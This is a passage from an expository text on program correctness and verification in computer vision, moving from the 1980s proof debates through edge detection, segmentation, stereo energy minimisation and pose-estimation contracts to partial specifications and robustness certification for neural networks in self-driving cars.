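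The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) argued that all applied mathematics has the limitation Fetzer described. A theorem about a mathematical model applies to the world only to the extent that the model fits it, and usually nobody can prove the fit. Barwise printed a letter from Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, who noted similarly that one can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. People rely on such predictions because experience supports the model. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and understand them well. He called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and found signs of it among the verifiers.

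This seems to be the right answer to Fetzer. Barwise conceded the theoretical limit but rejected the pessimistic conclusion. He also answered De Millo and colleagues, noting that programmers can write programs with later proof in mind and that automatic checkers might catch faulty proofs.

Barwise then raised a problem he considered more serious than unreliable hardware. He distinguished *program correctness*, meaning that the program carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, meaning that the machine does its job in the world. The second requires modeling the users and their surroundings as well as the computer, and he thought these were much harder to model than the computer or the solar system. He wrote that many so-called bugs are situations the designers failed to anticipate.

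### Correct programs and pleasant ones

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proof, agreed with more of this than his reputation suggests. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra (1988) called a program "half a conjecture". He said that the other half was its specification and that the programmer's job was to prove the whole conjecture. He proposed an introductory course in which students would prove their programs correct and never run them. The university would not install the programming language, so that students would not be tempted to run their programs.

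*Communications* printed the talk with seven responses and a reply from Dijkstra. Its editor, Denning (1989), introduced the debate in *Teaching Computing Science*. In his reply, Dijkstra described a specification as a "logical firewall" between two problems. The *correctness problem* is how to design a machine that meets the specification, and the *pleasantness problem* is whether we would like to have a machine that meets it. He thought symbol manipulation was the best method for the correctness problem, and psychology and experiment were best for the pleasantness problem.

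The door finder shows why the separation is useful. Once engineers have proved that the program applies the shape condition correctly, they know that its 70 mistakes come from the condition, not the code, so they can stop looking for bugs and work on the condition.

Winograd objected in the same debate that Dijkstra had left the hard work to somebody else. He asked how to write a formal specification for a drawing program, including what should happen when a user drags the cursor outside the window while drawing a rectangle. Dijkstra conceded that choosing a specification "may be far from obvious" and that students would need more than his one course. The two men disagreed about how much of the difficulty of programming lies on each side of the firewall, but by this point neither claimed that a proof shows a specification to be good.

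Another respondent, M. H. van Emden, thought most of the trouble with software lies on the pleasantness side. He favored formal specifications and proofs but expected them to eliminate only the minor part, because people often do not know what they want until they see a program run. He wanted to teach students to run programs "to debug the specifications".

### Specifying first or running first

Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks asked in 1987 whether anyone can specify the problems of artificial intelligence before programming them. They contrasted writing a specification and a proof first with running a program and revising it. Guzmán developed SEE by running and revising it.

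Programmers of other large systems described their work in similar terms. Richard Karp, who also responded to Dijkstra, quoted two Berkeley colleagues. Richard Fateman called programming a process of discovery toward a goal that is incomplete at the start. John Ousterhout said that many of the subtlest bugs in his group's system, Sprite, arose because the group's view of how it should behave turned out to be wrong. De Millo and colleagues had given the example of SYNCHEM, a program that works out ways to synthesize organic chemicals. The program works if it synthesizes the chemical, and they could not see how to turn that standard into something provable. But its makers could still try to increase the number of chemicals it handled.

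The two ways of working are compatible, however. Van Emden advised writing a formal specification, deriving a program from it, running the program, and then correcting the specification. Sugihara likewise repaired his condition for line drawings after it turned out to be too strict. Because the condition was exact, he could work out which equations caused the trouble.

David Parnas, a software engineer, added in the same debate that no engineering profession treats mathematics and testing as alternatives. Engineers test both to find mistakes in their calculations and to check whether the mathematical model fits the device.

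### How perception differs from payroll

Fetzer's objection applies equally to a payroll program and a door finder, because both run on hardware that can break. De Millo and colleagues' complaints about length and change probably apply more to the payroll program, because the railroad had thousands of pay rates, while the shape condition for doors fits in one sentence.

The informal step is different. A railroad's own rules and agreements largely determine what it owes its workers, so a complete specification may exist, even if it is tedious to write. People with the proper authority can settle unclear cases. But no one can settle which grids of pixels show a door simply by ruling on it, because that depends on what was in front of the camera.

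Smith's objection is also more serious for perception. A payroll program usually receives hours and job grades, which people have already sorted into the categories its rules use. A vision program receives only brightness values and has to find the categories itself, so the argument that it does its task depends heavily on assumptions about light, surfaces and viewpoints. The blocks world, with its flat faces and three-faced corners, was close to a systematic domain, but most streets and buildings are not.

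Perception is easier to test by experiment than missile defense. People can usually look at a picture and tell whether it shows a door, so engineers can check a shape condition against thousands of pictures with modest effort. Nobody could do the same for the missile defense system the United States was planning in 1985, which Smith hoped would never be tested under real conditions. But a test on pictures can reveal only the problems that occur in those pictures, just as a test of the Thule radar with the moon below the horizon would not have revealed the false assumption.

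## Edges, segments, stereo and pose: optimal by a chosen score, 1986 to 2022

Sugihara's exact condition for line drawings is pass or fail, and a slightly crooked pyramid fails. Photographs are much noisier than sketches, so researchers who worked with them needed substitutes that tolerate small errors. Many used a score, which assigns a number to every possible output, and had the program search for the output with the best number. The specification is then that no other output scores better, and for some scores researchers could prove that their programs meet it or come very close.

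A proof that an output has the best score does not show that the output is correct. If someone has measured the ground truth, researchers can compare the output with it. They can also score the ground truth itself, which turned out to be the more revealing test.

### Canny's edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It is the first stage of many vision programs, including some that extract line drawings from photographs of blocks. A typical detector slides a *filter*, a short list of weights, along a row of pixels. At each position it multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching weight and adds the products. Suppose the weights are −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and the brightness jumps from 10 to 50. Far from the jump, the sum is 0. As the filter crosses the jump, the sum goes through 40, 80, 120, 80 and 40, and the detector marks an edge at the peak.

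Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, worked out which weights are best. He used three criteria:

- *Detection*: the detector should rarely miss a real edge point or mark a false one.
- *Localization*: the marks should lie close to the center of the true edge.
- *Single response*: one edge should produce one mark.

For a filter f that extends a distance W on each side of its center, and an edge that is a clean step, Canny measured detection by Σ and localization by Λ:

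Σ = |∫ f(x) dx| / √(∫ f(x)² dx), with the upper integral running from −W to 0

Λ = |f′(0)| / √(∫ f′(x)² dx)

Σ is the ratio of the filter's response at the edge to its typical response to noise. Λ is larger when noise shifts the peak of the response less. Stretching a filter to four times its width doubles Σ and halves Λ, so a wider filter finds fainter edges but places them less accurately. The product ΣΛ does not change with width, and Canny used it as the score.

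Canny first maximized this product without the single-response criterion. The optimum is a filter with the same shape as the edge, like the six weights above, and it works badly on noisy images. Its response rises to the peak along a straight slope, noise adds many small bumps to the slope, and the detector marks each bump as another edge. The mathematics was correct, and Canny traced the problem to the detection criterion, which measures the response only at the center of the edge and ignores the bumps a few pixels away. He added the single-response criterion to limit how close together the noise peaks can be.

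With this limit the problem probably can't be solved with a formula, so Canny searched for the best filters numerically. The filter he chose has a product of 1.12. The first derivative of a Gaussian (the slope of a bell curve) has nearly the same shape and takes much less computing in two dimensions. Its product is 0.92, about 20% worse. Canny used this approximation in all his experiments because he thought people would struggle to see the difference on real images.

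Which filter is "optimal" also depends on how the criteria are weighted. A filter slightly worse at avoiding multiple responses has a product of 1.57. Canny warned against treating his filter as the final word "even with respect to the criteria we have used".

His derivation assumes that an edge is a locally straight step in brightness, and that the noise is random, follows a bell curve and has no pattern from pixel to pixel. These domain assumptions are often close enough for finding sharp changes in brightness, but the derivation shows little about how to find the outlines of objects. Shadows and poor contrast cause the same trouble here as they did for line drawings, and each stripe on a zebra makes a clean step where no object ends. In 2004 David Martin, Charless Fowlkes and Jitendra Malik scored edge detectors against boundaries that people had drawn by hand on photographs. A detector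 that combined brightness, color and texture did better than detectors that used only changes in brightness, but no detector matched the hand-drawn boundaries as closely as people matched each other's.

### Segments that are neither too coarse nor too fine

*Segmentation* divides an image into regions. In *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2004) wanted regions that people would find important and a precise statement of what their program produces. They proved the statement, but relied on a plausible rule about contrast to find important regions.

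A fixed threshold on contrast does not work well. In one test image, a region of strongly varying brightness sits inside a uniform one, and the uniform region borders a smooth ramp from dark to light. People see three regions. But neighboring pixels inside the varied region often differ more than pixels on opposite sides of the ramp's border, so a threshold high enough to keep the varied region whole also merges the ramp with the uniform region. The rule therefore compares the contrast between two regions with the contrast inside each.

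The program treats the image as a graph. Each pixel is a node, and an edge of the graph joins two neighboring pixels and carries a weight, such as their difference in brightness. (These edges have nothing to do with Canny's.) For a region C containing |C| pixels, the *internal difference* Int(C) is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that connects the whole region. The difference between two regions, Dif(A, B), is the smallest weight on any edge joining them. There is evidence for a boundary between A and B if

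Dif(A, B) > min( Int(A) + k/|A|, Int(B) + k/|B| ).

The user chooses the constant k, and a larger k favors larger regions. A single pixel has no internal difference, so without the k term almost any contrast would count as a boundary around it.

A segmentation is *too fine* if it contains two regions with no evidence for a boundary between them. It is *too coarse* if some of its regions can be split to give a segmentation that is not too fine. Every image has at least one segmentation that is neither. A single region covering the whole image cannot be too fine. If it is too coarse, we can replace it with a finer segmentation that is not too fine, and repeat this until the result is not too coarse. Each replacement adds at least one region, so the process must stop.

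The actual program works in the other direction and is much faster. It starts with every pixel as its own region and goes through the edges from lowest weight to highest. If an edge joins two different regions and its weight is no more than the right-hand side of the inequality, the program merges them. It never undoes a merge or goes back to an edge it has passed.

A *greedy* method like this could easily go wrong, but this one provably avoids both faults. Suppose the program reaches an edge and does not merge the two regions the edge joins. Then the edge's weight exceeds Int + k/size for at least one of them, say A. All later edges weigh at least as much, so A will never merge with anything and is already final. The program passed over every edge between two regions of the output in this way, so each such edge weighs more than the final threshold of at least one of the regions it joins.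 The output therefore cannot be too fine.

To see that the output is not too coarse, suppose someone could split its regions and still have evidence for every boundary. Take the lightest edge that crosses one of the new boundaries. Its weight exceeds the threshold of one of the pieces it joins, say A. Every edge in A's spanning tree is lighter than this one, so the program assembled A before it processed any edge from A to the rest of the original region. All of those edges exceed A's threshold, so the program would not have merged A with the rest, and the original region could not have formed.

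A hypothetical row of nine pixels shows how little this guarantees about objects. The first three show a wall, the next three show a person's gray coat, and the last three show the same person's white scarf. Their brightness values are

100, 101, 100, 102, 103, 102, 150, 151, 150.

With k set to 6, the program first processes the six edges of weight 1, producing three regions of three pixels each. Each region has an internal difference of 1 and a threshold of 1 + 6/3 = 3. The edge between wall and coat weighs 2, so the program merges them. The edge between coat and scarf weighs 48, so it stays a boundary. The result is provably neither too coarse nor too fine, even though it joins a person's coat to the wall and separates it from their scarf.

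The correct segmentation, with the wall in one region and the person in the other, is too fine by the definition, because a difference of 2 is not evidence for a boundary when the wall's threshold is 3. The same is true for any k of 3 or more. For k below 3, the correct segmentation is too coarse, because splitting the coat from the scarf gives a segmentation with evidence for every boundary. So no program that meets this specification can segment this row correctly, whatever k the user picks.

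It would be unfair to blame Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher for this, since they were building a general tool for the early stages of vision and did not promise that its segments would match objects. As with the door finder, the proof also helps locate errors. If the coat merges with the wall, the rule is at fault, not the program's greedy shortcuts.

Ease of computation also influenced the rule. Dif uses only the smallest weight between two regions, so one pair of similar pixels on a long border can be enough to join them. The median weight would be less sensitive to a single pair, but Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher showed that finding a good segmentation then becomes NP-hard. They kept the smallest weight and reported that it works quite well in practice.

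### Stereo and the energy of the true answer

For stereo vision, researchers could measure the right answer, which made the comparison much more precise. A nearby object appears in slightly different places in the images from two cameras set side by side. The sideways shift, in pixels, is the *disparity*, and it is larger for nearer objects. A stereo program assigns a disparity to every pixel, which produces a depth map.

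The usual score is an *energy*, which should be as low as possible. If l(p) is the disparity that the program assigns to pixel p, the energy is

E = Σ d(p, l(p)) + λ Σ w(p, q) V(l(p) − l(q)).

The *data term* on the left adds up the difference in color between each pixel and its supposed match in the other image. The *smoothness term* on the right adds a penalty for each pair of neighboring pixels with different disparities, since most neighbors show the same surface. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. For Tsukuba, a standard pair of test photographs, *A Comparative Study of Energy Minimization Methods for Markov Random Fields* (Szeliski, Zabih and colleagues, 2008) allowed 16 disparities, set λ to 20, and let V be the size of the jump in disparity, capped at 2. The weight w is normally 1 but rises to 2 where brightness hardly changes, because a jump in depth is less likely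 there.

Probability theory justifies the energy under the domain assumption that matching errors and depth maps follow the probabilities that its two terms encode. The depth map with the lowest energy is then the most probable one given the photographs.

Finding the lowest energy is NP-hard for most energies of this kind, so for years a poor depth map could mean either that the energy described depth badly or that the program had failed to minimize it. Better minimization methods arrived around 2000. One version of *graph cuts* picks a disparity, finds the best set of pixels to switch to it, and repeats with other disparities until no such switch lowers the energy. In *belief propagation*, the program passes numbers between neighboring pixels that summarize how much each disparity would add to the energy.

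Tappen and Freeman (2003), in *Comparison of Graph Cuts with Belief Propagation for Stereo*, gave both methods the same energy to minimize. Graph cuts reached lower energies, but its disparity maps were not necessarily closer to the ground truth. Both methods also found maps with lower energy than the ground-truth map.

Two years later, Meltzer, Yanover and Weiss (2005), in *Globally optimal solutions for energy minimization in stereo vision*, found the exact minimum energy for standard test pairs in about 30 minutes. Szeliski and colleagues report that the graph-cut energies had been 0.018% to 3.6% above the minimum, and the belief-propagation energies 3.4% to 30% above it. The exact solutions were no more accurate than those from either method.

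Szeliski and colleagues then compared six methods on several tasks. One of them, *tree-reweighted message passing*, also calculates a lower bound on the energy of any map. A map whose energy is close to that bound is provably close to optimal, even if nobody knows the exact minimum. On Tsukuba the method came within 0.02% of the optimum. The true depth maps had substantially higher energies than the computed ones, partly because the energy does not account for *occlusion*, where one camera sees a surface that something hides from the other. But even when the researchers counted only the pixels that both cameras could see, the true maps had higher energies than the maps from every competitive method.

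Comparing the energy of the true map with that of the map a program returns shows whether the energy or the search is at fault. Suppose the true map has an energy of 120 and the program returns a wrong map with an energy of 100. Even a program that always found the minimum would not return the true map, because at least one wrong map has a lower energy, so the energy is at fault. If the true map had an energy of 80 instead, the search would be at fault for missing a better-scoring map, though the energy might also be flawed. Both conclusions hold without knowing the minimum energy, as long as the ground truth is reliable.

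An invented example shows how a true disparity map can score worse than a false one. A thin vertical pole stands well in front of a wall. With the Tsukuba settings, each jump in disparity at the pole's sides adds a penalty of 20 × 2 = 40, so the true map has a penalty of 80 in each row of pixels. A map that leaves out the pole has no smoothness penalty, but each pole pixel now matches the wrong color in the other image, which adds a penalty of, say, 30. The total is 30 per row if the pole is one pixel wide and 60 if it is two pixels wide. Both are less than 80, so the map with the lowest total penalty has no pole. A pole three pixels wide stays in the map, since leaving it out would add 90. Lowering λ would keep the thin pole in the map, but it would also let more noise into the map of the wall.

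Minimizing this energy further could therefore improve results only a little. Optimizing a proxy harder can even make results worse, but here it mostly stopped helping. Szeliski and colleagues still thought good minimizers were important, because without one it is hard to tell how good an energy is.

### Repairing the energy

Kolmogorov and Rother (2006), in *Comparison of energy minimization algorithms for highly connected graphs*, tested an energy that accounts for occlusion. It covers the pixels of both images and gives an infinite penalty to any map in which one camera's line of sight passes through a surface visible to the other. The results below are for the three test pairs with a usable true map. Energies are in thousands, and more negative is better. Percentages are the share of pixels visible to both cameras that have a disparity error greater than one.

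| Test pair | Graph cuts | True map | Belief propagation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sawtooth | −2,071 (0.56% wrong) | −2,027 | −2,020 (3.43% wrong) |
| Venus | −2,118 (1.20% wrong) | −2,069 | −2,021 (10.31% wrong) |
| Map | −3,460 (0.38% wrong) | −3,410 | −3,374 (1.21% wrong) |

With this energy, methods with lower scores also made fewer errors, and the true map's energy fell between those of the best and worst methods. Kolmogorov and Rother reasonably concluded that it was a better model. But the true map still had higher energy than the graph-cut result on all three pairs. They argued that no energy can have a minimum that is always correct, because stereo is inherently ambiguous. For example, a blank white wall can produce the same two images whether it is flat or slightly curved.

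The table also shows that a score can fail the test and still be useful. On the Map pair, the graph-cut result has lower energy than the true disparity map, but it is wrong at fewer than 1 pixel in 250. The test can show that the best-scoring answer differs from the true one, but not by how much. Passing the test would not guarantee an accurate result either, since a very different disparity map might have the same energy as the true one.

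In the measured ground-truth map for Venus, 0.47% of the pixels break the rule against seeing through surfaces. Applied strictly, the rule gives the map infinite energy, so Kolmogorov and Rother ignored those pixels when they scored it.

### Contracts for pose estimation

The *pose* of an object is its position and orientation. A program typically estimates it by matching points on a stored model of the object to points in an image or laser scan, then looking for the pose that fits the matches. Some matches, called *outliers*, are badly wrong. An ordinary least-squares fit gives outliers great influence because it squares every error, so researchers use scores that limit that influence. *Maximum consensus* counts how many matches a pose fits within a set tolerance. *Least trimmed squares* drops a fixed share of the matches, those that fit worst, and *truncated least squares* caps the penalty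 for each match.

These scores are hard to optimize. Heng Yang and Luca Carlone, among others, developed methods that can often prove that they have found the optimum. They replace the hard problem with an easier one, a *relaxation*, whose best score is at least as good as any real pose's score. If a real pose reaches that bound, it must be optimal. The stereo bound works on the same principle. The proof shows only that the pose has the best score, which does not guarantee that the pose is correct.

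Carlone's monograph *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) studies how far the optimum can be from the truth. An *estimation contract* is a set of conditions on the input under which an algorithm is guaranteed to return a good estimate. The monograph mostly reviews existing algorithms, including relaxations of the three scores above, and derives such conditions for them.

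A one-dimensional case, much simpler than Carlone's, shows how such a guarantee is possible. A robot measures its distance to a pallet ten times and looks for the optimum, the distance that is within 2 cm of the most measurements. If at least six measurements are within 2 cm of the true distance, the optimum must also be within 2 cm of at least six. Two groups of six out of ten share at least two measurements. Any shared measurement is within 2 cm of both the true distance and the optimum, so the optimum is at most 4 cm from the true distance.

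The guarantee holds even if the true answer does not have the best score. Another distance may agree with seven measurements while the true distance agrees with six, but the two cannot differ by more than 4 cm. For a pose in three dimensions, the shared matches must also be well spread out. If they all lay on one line, the object could rotate around that line and still fit all of them.

This partly answers Smith's complaint about models and the world. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the specification S is that the program returns the optimum, the world assumption W is that most measurements are accurate, and the requirement R is that the error is at most 4 cm. R follows from S and W by the argument above. For the door finder, engineers could only count how often the shape condition agreed with people's labels. With a contract, a proof closes this part of the specification gap, but a fairly modest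 assumption about sensors must still be justified by other means.

The program usually cannot check that assumption from its input. Suppose six of the robot's measurements cluster around 340 cm and four around 300 cm because the program has confused two identical pallets. If the right pallet is 340 cm away, the contract applies and the answer is good. If it is 300 cm away, the program returns the same answer, with an equally valid certificate that no other distance fits more measurements, but the answer is off by about 40 cm. Because the ten measurements are the same in both cases, the engineers need other information, such as how often the matching step confuses pallets, to judge which case is likelier.

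When most measurements are outliers, a sound algorithm has to return several estimates. The contracts in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* give conditions under which at least one of them is close to the truth. In the pallet example, the robot can report every cluster of four or more measurements, which gives estimates of about 300 and about 340. If at least four measurements are accurate, one of the two must be nearly right. Another sensor, or a person, has to choose between them.

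Contracts of this kind work only when the requirement is geometric. Someone can measure the distance to a pallet with a tape, and an error of 4 cm has a clear meaning. The proof could not show that the object is a pallet, because there is no tolerance within which a measurement of pixels agrees with "pallet".

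## Neural networks without a written definition of the object, 2016 to 2026

A self-driving car has to recognize pedestrians, a task that no estimation contract covers. Its engineers usually use a *neural network*, a program that passes the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called *weights*, often millions of them. During *training*, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels people gave to a large set of example images.

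The door finder was inaccurate, but its engineers could prove that it applied their condition on height and width. A trained network has no such condition, so anyone who wants to prove something about it must first decide which property to prove.

### Half a definition of a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked which rules in the software part of ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for cars, could apply to a trained component. The standard relies on complete specifications, because engineers are supposed to refine each safety requirement in stages and check every stage against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian. By their weighted count, engineers without a specification can use only about half of the standard's verification and testing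 methods, even if they can understand the program.

They did not accept the training images as a replacement for a specification. A training set gives the right answer for only a finite number of images. Those images may not resemble what the car will meet, and dangerous situations are often rare among them. A specification also covers inputs that nobody has collected.

Their alternative is a *partial specification*, which settles some answers and leaves others open. They give two conditions for a pedestrian:

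- *Ped1*: the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. This is meant to be sufficient, so the program must report anything that meets it.
- *Ped2*: the object is less than eight feet tall. This is meant to be necessary, so the program must not report anything that fails it.

Ped1 is not a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, because a person in a wheelchair is not standing, and Ped2 is not a sufficient one, because a mailbox is also under eight feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki say only that the conditions hold with high likelihood, and both have exceptions. A mannequin has all the parts in Ped1 but is not a pedestrian, and a person on stilts may exceed the height limit in Ped2. The two conditions contradict each other on a nine-foot statue of a standing man, because Ped1 requires the program to report it as a pedestrian and Ped2 forbids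 this.

Even without such exceptions, the two conditions leave most of the problem unsolved. Engineers could prove that a program meets both even if it reports every object under eight feet tall, including mailboxes. They could prove the same of a program that reports only standing figures with all their limbs visible, which would miss everyone in a wheelchair.

Ped1 also uses undefined words. Salay and Czarnecki translate it into logic as a statement that the object contains two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head. (The printed formula doesn't require the figure to stand or the head to be attached, so it is weaker than the English.) To check the formula on a grid of pixels, a program has to decide which pixels show a leg, but "leg" is as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian", and "arm", "torso" and "head" are undefined too. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding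 problem*.

Ped2 looks safer than it is because it relies on height, which is a measurement. A program can't read a person's height from a single photograph without knowing how far away the person is, because a nearby child and a distant adult can fill the same number of pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest avoiding the grounding problem by describing the body as a jointed wire frame, which a program can fit directly to the pixels. They count this description as a specification because people can inspect it, even though the program still learns part of it from examples.

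Other partial specifications list changes that should not affect the answer. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the snow, or one pixel farther to the right. If F is the classifier and g is the change, the condition is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

This condition has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a pedestrian, but it can be too strong if taken literally. If a one-pixel shift never changes the answer, then a thousand such shifts don't change it either, even though the pedestrian may no longer be in the picture.

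### Better data, or an easier word

Because partial specifications leave so much open, Salay and Czarnecki also want written requirements that the data cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. Engineers might divide the inputs by weather, time of day and posture, then check that the set includes wheelchair users in the rain at night. This check is useful, but it covers only the situations somebody thought to list. The designers of the radar at Thule, for example, would not have listed the moon. Salay and Czarnecki admit that it is less clear how to handle cases nobody has thought of.

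Their most practical suggestion is to avoid the word "pedestrian" in requirements where possible. A program that detects every obstacle within 10 meters also detects every pedestrian in that range, so the requirement about obstacles is stronger. They think engineers can specify it precisely and meet it with radar, laser sensors and ordinary programming. In their version of the standard, engineers may use machine learning for a safety requirement only if an ordinary program cannot meet it acceptably.

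The stronger requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that it is not enough if a crash is unavoidable and the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. The car also needs to identify an obstacle to predict how it will move, since a pedestrian may step into the road and a mailbox will not. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag satisfies the requirement but may cause a collision behind it.

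When the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car can use Ped2 as a fallback and treat the object as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki say that using this rule for all objects would be unrealistic. The fallback also doesn't help when the network is confident in a wrong answer.

### Specifying the whole car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they first circulated in 2016, proposed to leave the network without a specification. They thought that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary" if engineers specify the behavior of the entire system. Their example is a car that keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this for an automatic braking system as

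G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ].

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and a nearby object, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula has no terms for pixels or pedestrians.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, it is a requirement because it is about real positions in the world. It is a fairly good one, but a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it, and a carefully driven car violates it when another driver cuts in too closely.

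A safety proof that uses the formula still needs an assumption about the network. Suppose the car travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If Δ is 2 meters, it has to start braking before a stationary obstacle is 42 meters away. The proof therefore has to assume that the network will have reported every such obstacle by then. Nobody can prove this from the network's weights alone, because the assumption is about obstacles rather than pixels, and obstacles have no written definition.

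Seshia and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They had worked out ways to derive constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole car, but they say these constraints show where to search for failures and do not specify the network. The constraints are still valuable because they separate the mistakes that matter from those that don't. In the example above, the car can safely miss an obstacle at 200 meters but not at 42.

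### Specifying a success rate

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the learned component a specification that is not formal. It consists of performance measures, acceptable values for them, and the context that explains why those values are acceptable.

Berry's example is a program that looks for stop signs. It searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one, and returns 400 images, of which 190 are correct. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. The program may meet a specification for collecting training images, because people can sort through 400 images faster than 1,000 and throw out the mistakes. With the same scores, it can fail a specification for use in a moving car, where nobody has time to check. The car would keep stopping for signs that aren't there, and the drivers behind might hit it.

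For the car, Berry suggests the program should do at least as well as people at the same task. Berry guesses that people would score about 99% on both measures, and notes that someone needs to test this.

This scheme is closer to the task than any geometric condition because it compares the program's answers with people's. But nobody can prove that the program meets it. Engineers have to measure the scores on a sample of images and assume that the sample represents the roads where the car will drive. Berry also accepts that the final decision takes judgment, for example when one score just misses its threshold and the others pass.

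A percentage also doesn't show which cases a program gets wrong. A program that finds 99% of stop signs might miss every sign partly covered in snow, which would matter a great deal in a town where it snows all winter.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Researchers who wanted to prove something about the network itself mostly compared its answers with each other. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed that nobody can write down the right steering angle for every road, but it is easy to specify that the angle should not change much when only the lighting changes.

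Their program, VeriVis, checks such properties by trying every case. A picture can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but pixel positions and brightness values are whole numbers, so most tiny differences in angle disappear in rounding. For an image 299 pixels square and rotations of up to two degrees either way, VeriVis has to try at most 95,496 angles. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen vision systems with twelve kinds of change, including rotation, blurring and brightness. They found thousands of violations, and verified the properties for about 32% of the images on average.

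Most verifiers study a different kind of change. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that people could not see any difference. The property that rules this out is *local robustness*. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define it as follows. A classifier F is locally robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if

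for every image x′, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x′) = F(x).

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ distance. It is one of the ℓp distances.

This has the same form as Hoare's specifications. The precondition is that x′ is close to x, and the postcondition is that x′ gets the same label as x. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still defines a specification as one condition on the input and another on the output.

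A hypothetical classifier for two-pixel images shows how a proof works. It answers "left" if the left pixel is brighter than the right one, and "right" otherwise. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the left pixel is 0.6 and the right one is 0.2, so the answer is "left". Each pixel can change by at most ε. If ε is 0.1, the left pixel stays between 0.5 and 0.7 and the right one between 0.1 and 0.3. The left pixel is always brighter, so the classifier is robust at this image. If ε is 0.25, the left pixel can fall to 0.35 while the right one rises to 0.45, and this pair is a counterexample.

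For a real network, a verifier can carry ranges like these through every layer. The ranges tend to come out too wide because the calculation partly ignores that many of the values depend on the same pixels. If the final range is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best tools in this yearly contest work roughly this way. The verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. Timeouts are common on hard cases because the general problem is NP-complete.

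Rounding errors complicate this scheme. In earlier contests the judges accepted a counterexample whose input fell slightly outside the stated limits. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the judges required the altered input to lie exactly within the limits. They still allowed a small error in the network's output, but a counterexample that needed this allowance could not count against a tool that had proved the property.

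### Robust and wrong

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is locally robust at every image, for any ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) use such a classifier to show that a robustness certificate need not carry any useful information. The classifier resembles the program that satisfied Hoare's condition for division by setting its variables to convenient values.

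Requiring robustness at every image would not help either. If any two images within ε of each other must have the same label, the classifier has to be constant, because a series of tiny changes can turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog. Some researchers avoid this by letting the network decline to answer for images that lie between two classes.

Researchers usually guard against constant classifiers by reporting *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust. A constant classifier scores only 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained to be easy to certify. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and a limit of 1/255 lets each pixel value change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

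| Images | Limit ε | Correct label | Correct label and proved robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Certified accuracy depends on labels supplied by people, which a car on the road does not have. The formula for local robustness compares F(x′) with F(x), and F(x) may be wrong. If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a verifier may be able to prove that it would make the same mistake on every similar image. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker may have altered the image before it reaches the network. The certificate then shows how far the altered image is from the nearest change of label, and the new label may be the correct one. They worry that users will treat certificates as a general guarantee and neglect other protections.

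The distance itself can also be wrong for the task. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for pictures that lie within the permitted distance of an original but show something different. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only standard set on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. Researchers had certified networks for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large allowance, because changes of up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray.

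To find such pictures automatically, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted examples of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and used it to alter the original within the limit. They made 100 images this way for each kind of limit. One of them also used a pixel editor to try to turn 50 digits into different ones by hand. They then had 40 people each label 100 digits, some altered and some ordinary. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

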